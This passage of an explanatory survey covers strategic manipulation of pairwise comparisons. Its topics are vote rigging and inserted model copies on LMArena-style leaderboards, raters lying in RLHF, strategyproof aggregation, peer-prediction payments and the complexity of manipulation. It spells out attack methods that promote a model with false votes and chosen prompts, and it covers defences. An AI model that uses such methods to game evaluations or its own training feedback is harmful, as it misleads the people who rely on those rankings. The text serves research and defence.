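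Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) simulated strategic voting in *Leaderboard Hacking*, using more than 100,000 real LMArena votes on 55 models. They picked a model to promote and added votes on random pairs, up to about 10% of the original total. For each pair, they calculated which vote would help the chosen model more and cast it, even when the pair didn't include that model.

Models rose by up to 20 places, and 23 of the 55 (42%) rose by more than ten. Every model below second place could gain at least one place. Some models rose two or three places with false votes amounting to less than 2% of the total. Models just below a cluster of close competitors were the easiest to promote, because a small change in score moved them past several at once.

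Fleisig and colleagues also tried a simpler rule that needs no calculation. The voter chooses the promoted model if it appears, and otherwise the weaker of the two. Voter 3 on the hiring committee lied in the same way when she favoured c and d over a. The largest rise was 15 places, but the rule worked better than the more elaborate method near the top of the table, where it took 15 models into the top five, compared with eight.

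*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier simulation that separates the effect of votes on unrelated pairs. It used about 1.7 million votes on 129 models. With so many models, a manipulator who votes falsely only when her favourite appears misses nearly all her opportunities to influence the ranking. With 20,000 new votes, that approach raised a model by four places on average, while manipulating every pair raised it by about ten. When the promoted model was set never to appear, false votes on the other models still raised it by five or six places.

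The two studies agree fairly well. The 20,000 votes were little more than 1% of the votes already recorded, and Min and colleagues found that hundreds of votes could be enough to improve a model's rank. Honest votes cast at the same time gave little protection, since even 100,000 of them lowered the promoted model by at most about one place.

In both studies, the researchers replayed old votes and did not change a live ranking. Their main results also assume that the manipulator can recognise the anonymous models. Larger leaderboards are somewhat harder to manipulate, since Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of false votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of honest ones. LMArena's main text ranking has over 5 million votes, so 2% of them would be more than 100,000. One person could not cast that many by hand, but an organised group or a program might. The site's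 smaller rankings, such as those for coding and search, have about as many votes as the simulation and are easier to manipulate.

### Inserted models and chosen prompts

A developer can also improve a model's rank by adding more options, even when every vote is honest. Suppose someone adds option e to the nine-voter example, a slightly worse version of b that every voter places directly below b. Option b gains nine wins over e, while a gains only five, from the voters who already preferred a to b. The score for a rises from 12 to 17 and the score for b rises from 11 to 20, which puts b ahead of a.

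To test how much copies of one model could raise another's rank, Fleisig and colleagues added ten copies of whichever existing model helped it most. Most models that benefited rose by one to seven places, but one jumped from 19th to 4th. They also removed whole families of models from the real data to see whether those families were already affecting the ranking. Including a family shifted some unrelated models by up to four places, though random gaps in the data explain part of this.

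Copies can also help by luck, because a producer can advertise whichever copy happens to rank highest. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) used LMArena data from January 2026 to simulate producers who submit identical copies of their own model. The simulation assumed that the Bradley–Terry model was exactly right, so the votes for each copy differed only by chance. With one extra copy, some models gained seven places or more, and the gains were larger when there were few votes per pair.

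Visitors can also choose prompts that suit their favourite model and then vote honestly. When Fleisig and colleagues added up to 10,000 comparisons in a model's best language, one model rose from 33rd to 18th with prompts in Hungarian. As few as 500 such comparisons changed some models' ranks. When they grouped prompts by type of task instead, such as mathematics or creative writing, models rose by up to 14 places.

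| What the manipulator changes | Are the votes false? | Largest rise (55 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Votes, with the best answer recalculated each time | yes | 20 places |
| Votes, by the simple rule | yes | 15 places |
| Models entered (ten copies) | no | 15 places |
| Prompts | no | 15 places |
| Models entered and prompts together | no | 45 places |

A strategyproof rule would deal only with the first two rows, because the other three attacks need no lies.

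### Defending a leaderboard

The defences also have to differ. A site can counter inserted models by refusing many similar entries from one source or by changing how it counts wins. Fleisig and colleagues adapted a variant of the Borda rule that gives 1 point for a first place, 1/2 for a second, 1/3 for a third and so on, so that weak options at the bottom of the list have little effect. Giving more weight to wins by strong models in this way reduced the largest rise that inserted models produced from 15 places to eight, but the average rise increased slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81. They did not test the change against false votes.

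Fleisig and colleagues cite studies of elections in two Pacific states, Kiribati, which has used the ordinary Borda rule, and Nauru, which uses this variant. Politicians and voters in both countries tried strategic voting and nomination, but the tactics seem to have worked far less well in Nauru.

A site can sort prompts into groups and give each group the same total weight, to limit the influence of voters who choose prompts that suit their favourite. This helps only if the groups match the categories a manipulator exploits, and she can pick any category in which her favourite does well.

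False votes are harder to stop. Fleisig and colleagues suggest verifying voters' identities and looking for accounts whose votes always help the same model, since an honest person's votes would sometimes hurt it. Among several filters Min and colleagues tested, suspending accounts that kept giving the same answer removed 80% of the gain from a crude attack. A statistical test for unusual voting patterns caught subtler attacks, but its detection rate fell to 20% when the manipulator cast about a fifth of her votes normally, and she still kept over 85% of her gain.

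They also tried discarding any vote for a model that was unlikely to win, judging by the existing scores. With the strictest threshold, which removed wins by models with less than a 30% chance, false votes still raised the promoted model by six or seven places instead of nine or ten. Such a filter also discards honest votes for unexpected winners, so a model that the early votes underrated would struggle to recover.

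### Raters who train a model

Developers also use pairwise comparisons to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of responses, and a program fits a score to each response, typically with the Bradley–Terry model. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. A rater who cares how the finished model behaves is in the same position as a voter.

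*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that fitted scores rank responses by Borda score even when raters disagree. Here, a response's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model flexible enough to give every response its own score.

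One example is a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its customers come from well-off families and would rather read about other things than the Pell Grant, an American aid scheme for low-income students. Training on their comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps the majority a little but hurts the poorer students a great deal. No method can always avoid this, because comparisons without information about the raters don't show how much each person has at stake.

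A low-income student in this example has a reason to lie. One comparison cannot convey how strongly she feels, but she can lower the score of the content that competes with the grant by falsely saying she prefers irrelevant responses to that content. Siththaranjan and colleagues infer this incentive from known properties of the Borda rule and did not test whether raters act on it.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains the language model on the comparisons without first fitting separate scores, also favours responses in Borda order. The order depends on which alternatives the centre samples. In the paper's example, two equally large groups of raters disagree about three responses. Raising the third response's share of the sample from 2% to 4% reverses the order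 of the other two, even with unlimited data and no change in anyone's preferences. As on the leaderboards, whoever chooses the comparisons can influence the ranking even if no rater lies.

### How much damage can one rater do?

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who want to steer the finished model. It describes each response by a list of features, such as length or politeness, and assumes that a rater's reward is a weighted sum of these features. The rater's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, so she chooses the response with the higher reward more often when the difference in reward is larger. A rater who lies answers as if she had different weights.

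Suppose there are two features and two responses. Response a has ½ of each feature, while b has ¾ of the first and none of the second. Rater 1 cares only about the first feature and rater 2 only about the second. The centre wants the response with the highest total reward.

| | Total for a | Total for b | Chosen | Rater 1's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 1 | ¾ | a | ½ |
| Rater 1 pretends to dislike the second feature | ½ | ¾ | b | ¾ |

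In a direct comparison of a and b, rater 1's honest answers would favour b 56% of the time. Her false weights raise this to 68%. She exaggerates a real preference, as the AHP expert did by reporting 1/9 instead of 1/3. The same lie also succeeds against a method that maximises the reward of the worst-off rater.

A single liar can do far more harm than this. In an example with eleven raters, each may give a feature a weight of up to 10. Ten of them put a weight of 1 on accuracy and care about nothing else. The eleventh cares only about a second feature. Response a is very accurate, while response b has a trace of the second feature and a lot of a third that nobody wants. If the eleventh rater claims a weight of 10 on the third feature, she outweighs the other ten together and the centre chooses b. The other ten then lose all the accuracy of a so that she can gain a trace of the second feature.

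Kleine Buening and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that one liar can make the result almost as bad as possible, however many comparisons the centre collects. This is a worst case, in which the honest raters use only a small part of the scale and the liar's preferred response happens to have the useless feature. The centre could prevent this lie, though not all lies, by giving every rater's weights the same overall size.

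Requiring strategyproofness can also greatly reduce the total reward. With k raters, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible total. The proof turns any such method into a voting rule and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that the method must either follow one rater's preferences or choose between only two fixed responses. Suppose it follows one of ten raters, whose favourite response is worth 1 to her and nothing to the others. If another response is worth almost 1 to all ten, the method obtains a total of 1 when nearly 10 was possible. Allowing the method to choose randomly does not improve the guarantee.

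### Taking the median of the raters

Kleine Buening and colleagues get around this limit by making stronger assumptions. Their method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, extends the median rule for options on a line. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a rater's answers most probable.) It has five steps:

1. Fit the Bradley–Terry model to each rater's comparisons separately, which gives an estimate of her weights.
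2. Surround each estimate with a region that very probably contains the weights she reported. The more queries she has answered, the smaller the region.
3. For each feature, take the median of the raters' weights. Do this for every combination of weights in the regions, which gives a set of possible medians.
4. For each way the finished model could behave, calculate its reward under the least favourable of these medians.
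5. Choose the behaviour for which this worst-case reward is highest.

Using the median of the raters' weights instead of the average removes the gain from exaggerating. Suppose five raters give a feature the weights −3, −1, 1, 2 and 4. If the last rater reports 100 instead of 4, the average rises from 0.6 to 19.8, but the median stays at 1. As with options on a line, she can only move the median away from her own weight.

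With several features, this is not enough, because a rater might accept a worse result on one feature to gain on another. The method therefore assumes that the finished model can set each feature independently within fixed limits. The model then does best by maximising every feature with a positive median and minimising the rest. With an odd number of raters and exact estimates, this is a majority vote on each feature, so honesty is best for the same reason as in any vote between two options.

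That assumption often fails. A response can't be both very short and very thorough. In the example with two responses, rater 1's lie worked because getting more of the first feature meant giving up the second.

Even when the assumption holds, the centre has to estimate the weights from a limited number of answers, and the errors leave a small incentive to lie. With d features and n comparisons per rater, a rater can gain at most

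C · κ · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

with probability 1 − δ. Here C is a constant, and κ is larger if her comparisons reveal little about some of the ways the finished model could behave. Making the possible gain half as large takes roughly four times as many comparisons.

A second bound limits how far the average reward falls short of the best possible:

C · √(d · log(k/δ) / k) + C · k · κ* · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

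Adding raters shrinks the first term, which comes from using the median instead of the average, but increases the second, which comes from estimation errors. In the second term, κ* measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best behaviour. If the number of raters doubles, each must answer about four times as many queries to keep the second term from growing, so the total number of queries rises about eightfold.

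The first term also requires the median and the average of the raters' weights to be equal in the population, a condition that Kleine Buening and colleagues do not state. Suppose 80% of raters give a feature a weight of −1 and 20% give it +10. The average is 1.2, so the feature raises total reward, but the median stays at −1 however many raters there are. The Pell Grant example is similar, with a large group mildly against and a small group strongly in favour. The method would protect the small group from other raters' lies but still decide against it.

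Kleine Buening and colleagues support their method with proofs, not experiments, so it is not clear how large the constants are in practice. Other researchers have proposed paying raters in ways that reward honesty, but this method does not use payments.

### Random dictatorship in a single model

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, also assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of features. They set aside how to estimate the weights and ask which ways of combining different people's weights are strategyproof.

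One answer is to hold a separate vote on every choice the finished model will face, counting only which response each person prefers and not how strongly. Another is random dictatorship, in which one randomly drawn voter decides. Gibbard's theorem on lotteries allows this method. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single language model can give everyone the same expected reward as the lottery, or come as close to it as desired, so the developer doesn't need a separate model for each person. Language models already generate responses partly at random, so when people disagree, one model can give each person's preferred response some of the time.

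Random dictatorship can lose almost all of the available reward when a few people feel strongly and a large majority leans slightly the other way. Wojtowicz and colleagues looked for this pattern in real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses (the last from 2,387 people). They did not find it, and random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best possible reward in all four cases. However, the participants had no reason to lie, and the researchers had selected or constructed the features.

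They also conclude that pooling everyone's comparisons in ordinary RLHF is strategyproof if raters always name the response they prefer and the finished model faces the same mix of queries as the raters did. This is compatible with the link to Borda because the two results assume different uses of the fitted scores.

Suppose a system faces the nine voters' 27 comparisons again and chooses each option with its fitted probability. Expected wins equal observed wins, so on average it chooses a 12 times, b 11 times and c 4 times. If two b-supporters lie about a and c, these averages become 10, 11 and 6. The lies replace two choices of a with two of c, the option the liars like least, and b gains nothing. But if the system always chooses the strongest option, the same lies make it choose b instead of a every time.

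Honesty is therefore risky for raters if the finished model is trained to pick a single winner, but not if it reproduces their disagreement. Actual training falls between the two, since it pushes the model towards the highest scores but penalises it for moving too far from where it started. A milder problem arises when raters' honest answers vary from one occasion to the next. A rater can then gain by always naming the response she usually prefers, which makes her preference look stronger than it is.

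### Have raters been caught lying for influence?

No study appears to have documented raters giving false comparisons to steer a model. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) review the field and treat strategic feedback as a problem of designing better rules, but their argument is theoretical. Many raters are also paid by the task and may not care how the finished model behaves. Leaderboard voters with a commercial interest have a clearer motive to misreport, as would activists or employees rating responses on a subject they care about.

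Researchers have found inconsistency in real data. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examine two collections of human ratings and argue that many answers do not express a real preference. People may have no opinion, make one up on the spot or interpret a word like "helpful" in their own way. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The errors also leaned in particular directions, so collecting more answers would not cancel them out.

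Inconsistent raters are probably the more urgent problem for a developer, but removing them could make lying more effective. As in AHP, a careful liar can be perfectly consistent, so she would remain and contribute a larger share of the answers.

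## Can payments or computational difficulty keep voters honest?

A centre that worries about lying can change its aggregation rule, restrict its queries or give less influence to voters it suspects. It can instead try to make lying less attractive, either by paying voters so that honest answers earn more or by relying on the difficulty of working out which lie would help.

Paying for honesty is simple when the centre can check the answers, but it can't check whether a voter really prefers one essay to another. It has to judge her answer by other people's answers, which is called peer prediction. The simplest version pays two voters whenever they give the same answer to the same query. Both can get paid without reading anything by naming whichever option is listed first. A voter who expects to be in the minority also has a reason to hide her opinion.

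### A bonus and a penalty

Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed a payment for pairwise queries that avoids the simplest forms of this problem. Suppose a voter has compared a with b. The centre picks a third option, c, and two peers, one who has compared c with b and one who has compared c with a. It records each answer as +1 if the person named the first option in her pair and −1 if she named the second. If the voter's answer is s and the peers' answers are s₁ and s₂, her payment is

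s·s₁ − s·s₂

The voter earns a bonus for matching the first peer and pays a penalty for matching the second. Suppose she says she prefers a to b. If the peers prefer c to b and a to c, she gains 2, because her answer fits the ranking a≻c≻b. If they prefer b to c and c to a, she loses 2, because her answer completes a cycle. In all other cases the bonus and the penalty cancel.

A voter earns more on average by reporting honestly, because her preference for a over b is some evidence that a is a good option and b a poor one. She should therefore expect c to beat b more often than it beats a.

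For example, suppose the true order of three options is equally likely to be any of the six possible ones. People prefer the better of two neighbouring options 80% of the time, and the best option to the worst 90% of the time. A voter who prefers a to b then faces these possibilities:

| True order | Probability, given her preference | First peer prefers c to b | Second peer prefers c to a | Average payment for saying a |
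|---|---|---|---|---|
| a≻c≻b | 9/30 | 80% | 20% | 1.2 |
| c≻a≻b | 8/30 | 90% | 80% | 0.2 |
| a≻b≻c | 8/30 | 20% | 10% | 0.2 |
| c≻b≻a | 2/30 | 80% | 90% | −0.2 |
| b≻a≻c | 2/30 | 10% | 20% | −0.2 |
| b≻c≻a | 1/30 | 20% | 80% | −1.2 |

On average, she earns 0.4 by saying a and loses 0.4 by saying b. To avoid charging anyone, the centre can add 2 to every payment, which leaves the difference between the two answers unchanged.

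### When does the payment reward honesty?

The payment relies on strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if a beats b more than half the time and b beats c more than half the time, a must beat c more often than a beats b or b beats c. The Bradley–Terry model has this property. If a is three times as strong as b and b is three times as strong as c, then a beats b 75% of the time, b beats c 75% of the time, and a beats c 90% of the time.

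Payments can reward lying even when a beats c more than half the time. In an example from Chen, Feng and Yu, people pick the better of two neighbouring options 90% of the time but pick the best option, a, over the worst, c, only 60% of the time. An honest answer then loses about 0.21 on average, and a false one gains the same amount.

The model also treats voters as alike. It assumes that their answers vary by chance around the same underlying order, and that before anyone looks at the options, each is equally likely to be the better of any two. This is plausible for the quality of essays but much less plausible for politics. Chen, Feng and Yu give the example of people who buy new phones early for the technology and people who buy late and want something cheap and stable. If an early buyer prefers a to b and both her peers are late buyers who rank b≻c≻a, she loses 2 by being honest and gains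 2 by lying. The payment can therefore penalise an honest minority, as can methods that give outlying experts less influence.

Under these assumptions, Chen, Feng and Yu prove that honesty is a strict equilibrium, so a voter's expected payment falls if she alone stops being honest. They also prove that no other equilibrium in which everyone follows the same strategy pays more. If all voters always name the first option in the pair, or all answer at random, the average payment is zero. The theorem requires at least three voters and three options. For every pair, the centre must also have comparisons of both options with the same third option. Adding any missing comparisons makes the set of queries at most six times as large.

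In one other equilibrium, everyone reverses every answer and earns exactly as much as they would by being honest, because all the matches stay the same. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, prove that a large class of payment schemes can't avoid this unless the centre already knows something about how voters' opinions are distributed. A group of voters has no obvious reason to settle on this strategy, since it earns them nothing extra.

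### Agreeing on something irrelevant

Other kinds of collusion are easier and more profitable. Suppose that in the three-option example everyone names the alphabetically earlier option. A voter who compares a with c then always gains 2, because both peers' answers put b in the middle. The other two pairs pay nothing, so the average is 0.67, compared with 0.4 for honesty. No voter can gain by being the only honest one. The theorem doesn't rule this out because it counts these voters as following different strategies, with some always naming the first option in their pair and others the second, depending on the pair. Chen, Feng and Yu argue that unequal strategies need complex coordination, but voters need hardly any to follow alphabetical order.

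The centre can block this trick by hiding the labels. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) propose showing each voter the options under random labels and, when people compare the outputs of language models, shuffling and rephrasing the responses. But voters can also coordinate on features of the options themselves. For example, reviewers could rank papers by the authors' institutions, and Chen, Feng and colleagues accept that their payment scheme would then work less well.

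Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, show that this problem is general. A student grading an essay can see its length or grammatical mistakes at a glance, but judging its quality takes effort. If all the graders rely on the same superficial feature, they agree more often and work less. Gao and colleagues prove that no scheme based only on voters' reports can guarantee that honesty is the most profitable equilibrium for everyone, unless the centre knows in advance how the voters' information is distributed.

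Their remedy is to have a trusted person, such as a teaching assistant, check some of the answers. The centre pays a grader for matching the trusted answer when there is one and otherwise pays her a fixed amount. Her payment no longer depends on her peers, so careful and honest grading can become a dominant strategy. Suppose careful reading matches the assistant's answer 80% of the time and guessing matches it 50% of the time. With a €10 bonus for a match, a careful reader earns €3 more on average than a guesser when the answer is checked. If the grader values the effort of careful reading at 60 cents, the centre has to check more than one answer in five to make it worth her while.

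Gao and colleagues prove that, for all the suitable schemes they know of, the centre needs more checks if it uses peer payments for the unchecked answers. This is because peer payments also reward collusion, and the checks have to outweigh that reward. Their own checking scheme worked well over three years in a large class. But it doesn't help when the centre wants to know what voters themselves prefer, because no assistant can supply the correct answer.

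### Do payments work on real people?

Chen, Feng and Yu tested their payment on the sushi rankings used in the lying simulations. They focused on 249 women of similar age and background who had spent more than five minutes on their rankings. For each woman, they drew three kinds of sushi and two peers, repeated this 100 times, and averaged the payments. With the real rankings, 76.3% of the women had a positive average payment, as did 78.5% of all 5,000 people in the collection. When random answers replaced the real rankings, about half of the women did.

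The assumption of strong transitivity held for only 69% of the sets of three options in the smaller group, so the payment seems to tolerate moderate violations. But between a fifth and a quarter of people would have earned nothing or lost money by answering truthfully, and they would have done at least as well by reversing every answer. The participants received no actual money and had no reason to lie, so the test can't show how the payment would change anyone's behaviour.

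Experiments with real payments, all using older schemes, have had mixed results. According to Gao and colleagues, three studies found that people reported truthfully and another found that they colluded on uninformative answers. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) describes a study on Mechanical Turk in which participants answered truthfully more often for a fixed payment than for peer-prediction payments, so a centre could spend more money on peer prediction and get worse answers.

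Part of the difficulty may be that most of these guarantees concern average payments. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that a worker who gets a bonus only above a certain score, or a student who cares about her letter grade, may prefer a strategy that does worse on average but reaches the threshold more often.

A lottery can solve this. The centre turns payments of −2, 0 and 2 into chances of 0, 1/2 and 1 of winning a fixed prize. In the three-option example, an honest answer then wins 60% of the time and a false one 40%, so anyone who wants the prize should answer honestly. But luck plays a larger part, so each payment reveals less about the quality of a voter's work.

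*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* proposes another payment scheme, for voters who submit whole rankings. For each peer, a voter receives the number of pairs the two order the same way minus the number they order differently. With ten options, this equals 45 minus twice the Kemeny distance between their rankings. Under the paper's assumptions, an honest ranking is at least as likely as any other to earn at least any given amount, even if some voters judge more accurately than others. This did not hold at every payment level on the sushi data, but average payments fell as the researchers scrambled a person's ranking. The scheme needs at least two people to compare the same pair, while the bonus-penalty payment can work with a single query per voter.

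### When the result matters more than the money

All these payments mainly discourage laziness. Chen, Feng and Yu assume that voters care only about what they earn, and explicitly exclude people who want to distort the ranking, so their theorem doesn't cover a voter who misreports to change the result. The payment can deter such a voter only if she values it more than the change she expects to bring about.

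In the three-option example, a false answer costs 0.8 units on average. Suppose a committee member values her favourite's appointment at €1,000 and one false answer has a one-in-ten chance of securing it, so the lie is worth €100 to her. To deter it, the centre would have to set each unit at more than €125, and a single answer could then earn or cost her €250. Payments can be much smaller in a large crowd, where a single lie is less likely to change the result. If the chance is one in 100,000, the lie is worth only one cent, and a unit of little more than a cent is enough to deter it.

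An organised group is harder to deter. A developer who wants a higher place on a leaderboard could treat the lost payments as an advertising cost. If the group supplied enough of the answers, its members would often be one another's peers, and their false answers could even earn bonuses.

Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical. Payments are best suited to settings where voters already earn money for their answers and have little stake in the result, as with many raters of language models. A hiring committee, by contrast, could hardly pay its members according to how well they agree.

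### Lies that are hard to find

A liar also has to work out which lie will help. In 1989 Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick suggested that a rule might be safe in practice if this calculation is too difficult. They asked how hard it is for one voter who knows everyone else's ballot to find a ballot that makes a chosen option win, or to show that none exists. If this problem is NP-hard, no known method solves it quickly in every case.

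The Borda rule offers no protection of this kind. Conitzer and Walsh describe a "greedy" method of filling in the ballot from the top without revising any choice. The liar puts her chosen option first. In each later position, she puts any remaining option that would not overtake her chosen one with the points it earns there.

On the hiring committee, voters 1 and 2 together give 6 points to a, 4 to b, 2 to c and none to d. Voter 3 puts b first, which brings it to 7. If she put a second, it would reach 8 and win, so she puts c there instead. If she put a third, it would tie with b at 7 and win alphabetically, so she puts d third and a last. Her ballot is b≻c≻d≻a, the same lie that worked in the original example. With ten options, the method needs at most 45 such checks, although there are more than 3.6 million possible ballots.

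The method works because, once the liar has placed an option, the order of the options below it can't change its score. This also holds for the Copeland rule, which counts how many rivals each option beats by pairwise majority. Under the second-order Copeland rule, an option's score is the sum of the Copeland scores of the rivals it beats, so rearranging the options below it can change its score, and finding a successful lie becomes NP-hard.

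Finding a lie that helps the voter is also NP-hard under the single transferable vote (STV). In each round, the centre eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes and transfers its ballots to the voters' next choices. A liar may have to keep a weak option in the race so that a stronger rival drops out first, and this can change every later round.

| Rule | One liar | Two or more liars with equal votes |
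|---|---|---|
| Borda | easy | NP-hard |
| Copeland | easy | NP-hard |
| Knockout of pairwise majority votes | easy | easy |
| STV | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Ranked pairs | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The ranked pairs rule accepts pairwise majorities in order of size and skips any that would complete a cycle. Under Borda and Copeland, manipulation becomes computationally difficult once two liars have to coordinate their ballots.

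### Voters bound by earlier answers

These results assume that the liar can choose her whole ballot, but in adaptive elicitation she may have already answered some queries. Walsh (2008), in *Complexity of Terminating Preference Elicitation*, proves that this can make a successful lie harder to find. With three options and weighted votes, a coalition that can change its members' whole ballots can easily find a successful lie under the knockout and Copeland rules, but the problem is NP-complete if the coalition can change only some of its members' preferences.

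For example, suppose a knockout first matches a against b, and the winner then meets c. Four shareholders with 6, 10, 12 and 16 votes want c to win. They have already said that they prefer a to c, so a would beat c by one vote. c can therefore win only if b beats a and c then beats b. Among the other voters, b leads a by one vote and c leads b by one vote.

Therefore b needs at least 22 of the shareholders' 44 votes against a, and c needs at least 22 against b. But no shareholder can vote for both, because someone who prefers b to a and a to c must also prefer b to c. The four have to split their votes exactly in half, with 6 and 16 on one side and 10 and 12 on the other. If their earlier answers didn't bind them, they could all rank c first.

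Four people can find an equal split by trial and error, but splitting a long list of numbers into equal halves is NP-complete. The problem is hard only when the numbers are very large, since a standard technique handles small ones quickly. Walsh's proof therefore gives little protection against a single ordinary voter, who has at most six rankings to try when there are three options. Under the Borda rule, a voter bound by earlier answers can still find a risk-free lie in polynomial time once she knows the possible winners.

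The computational difficulty comes from requiring each voter's preferences to be transitive. Walsh cites work by Faliszewski and others on a form of bribery in which the altered preferences may form a cycle. In that setting, changing individual preferences under the Copeland rule was easy and changing whole ballots was hard, the reverse of Walsh's own result. A centre that wants this protection must therefore reject contradictory answers.

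A centre that tries to make lying computationally hard may also make it harder to tell when it can stop collecting votes. Walsh proves that, under the knockout rule with weighted votes and four or more options, a centre can easily tell when the winner is certain if it collects whole ballots, but the problem is intractable in the worst case if it collects individual preferences. Making lying hard doesn't always have this effect. Adding one round of pairwise contests before a plurality vote makes lying NP-hard for a coalition, but a centre that collects whole ballots can still easily tell when to stop.

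### Hard in the worst case, easy in most

NP-hardness means only that some cases become hard as the number of options or the size of the coalition grows. Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang observe in *When Are Elections with Few Candidates Hard to Manipulate?* that with a fixed number of options, a single liar who knows the other ballots can simply try every ranking.

They also give a much faster method for STV. It follows the eliminations round by round and considers two possibilities only when the liar's vote could save the option about to drop out. If she saves it, she has no further choices to make until that option is eliminated. The number of steps grows roughly as 1.62 to the power of the number of options, which is about 123 for ten options and 15,000 for twenty. Each step also requires a modest amount of vote counting. In a large election, one vote can rarely save an option, so the search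 usually ends sooner.

Tests confirm that STV is rarely hard to manipulate in practice. Conitzer and Walsh report that this method often found successful lies quickly, even with hundreds of options. Walsh obtained similar results for coalitions with weighted votes under the veto rule, where the option with the fewest last places wins. It was easy to find a successful lie, or to show that none existed, except in rather artificial elections that were almost exactly tied.

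Even a better-designed rule is unlikely to be hard to manipulate most of the time if the centre can compute its winner quickly, according to a theorem by Conitzer and Sandholm. The theorem concerns elections in which the liars can make either of exactly two options win, and in which an option never wins if the liars rank it last and the other one first. If at least 99% of elections have both properties, some fast method finds a successful lie in at least 99% of cases. The liars only have to try each of the two options at the top with the other at the bottom. Conitzer and Sandholm argue that elections usually have both properties.

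The theorem doesn't cover rules such as the Kemeny rule, under which even the honest result is hard to compute. A liar who tests many ballots has to compute the result many times, while the centre computes it only once. But if the result takes too long for the liar to compute, it may also take too long for the centre, and when there are few options, both can compute it fast enough.

Voters can also gain by lying without finding the best possible lie. On the simulated leaderboard, a simple rule that needed no calculation was enough to promote a model. Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang add that when software votes on people's behalf, an expert has to write a manipulation program only once and everyone can copy it.

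Uncertainty about other people's votes is probably a greater obstacle than computation. Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang prove that this uncertainty can make manipulation NP-hard even for a single voter, though again only in the worst case. The informed members in Kube and Puppe's experiment had only 24 possible ballots to check, but they rarely found a lie that helped them unless they could see how the others had voted.
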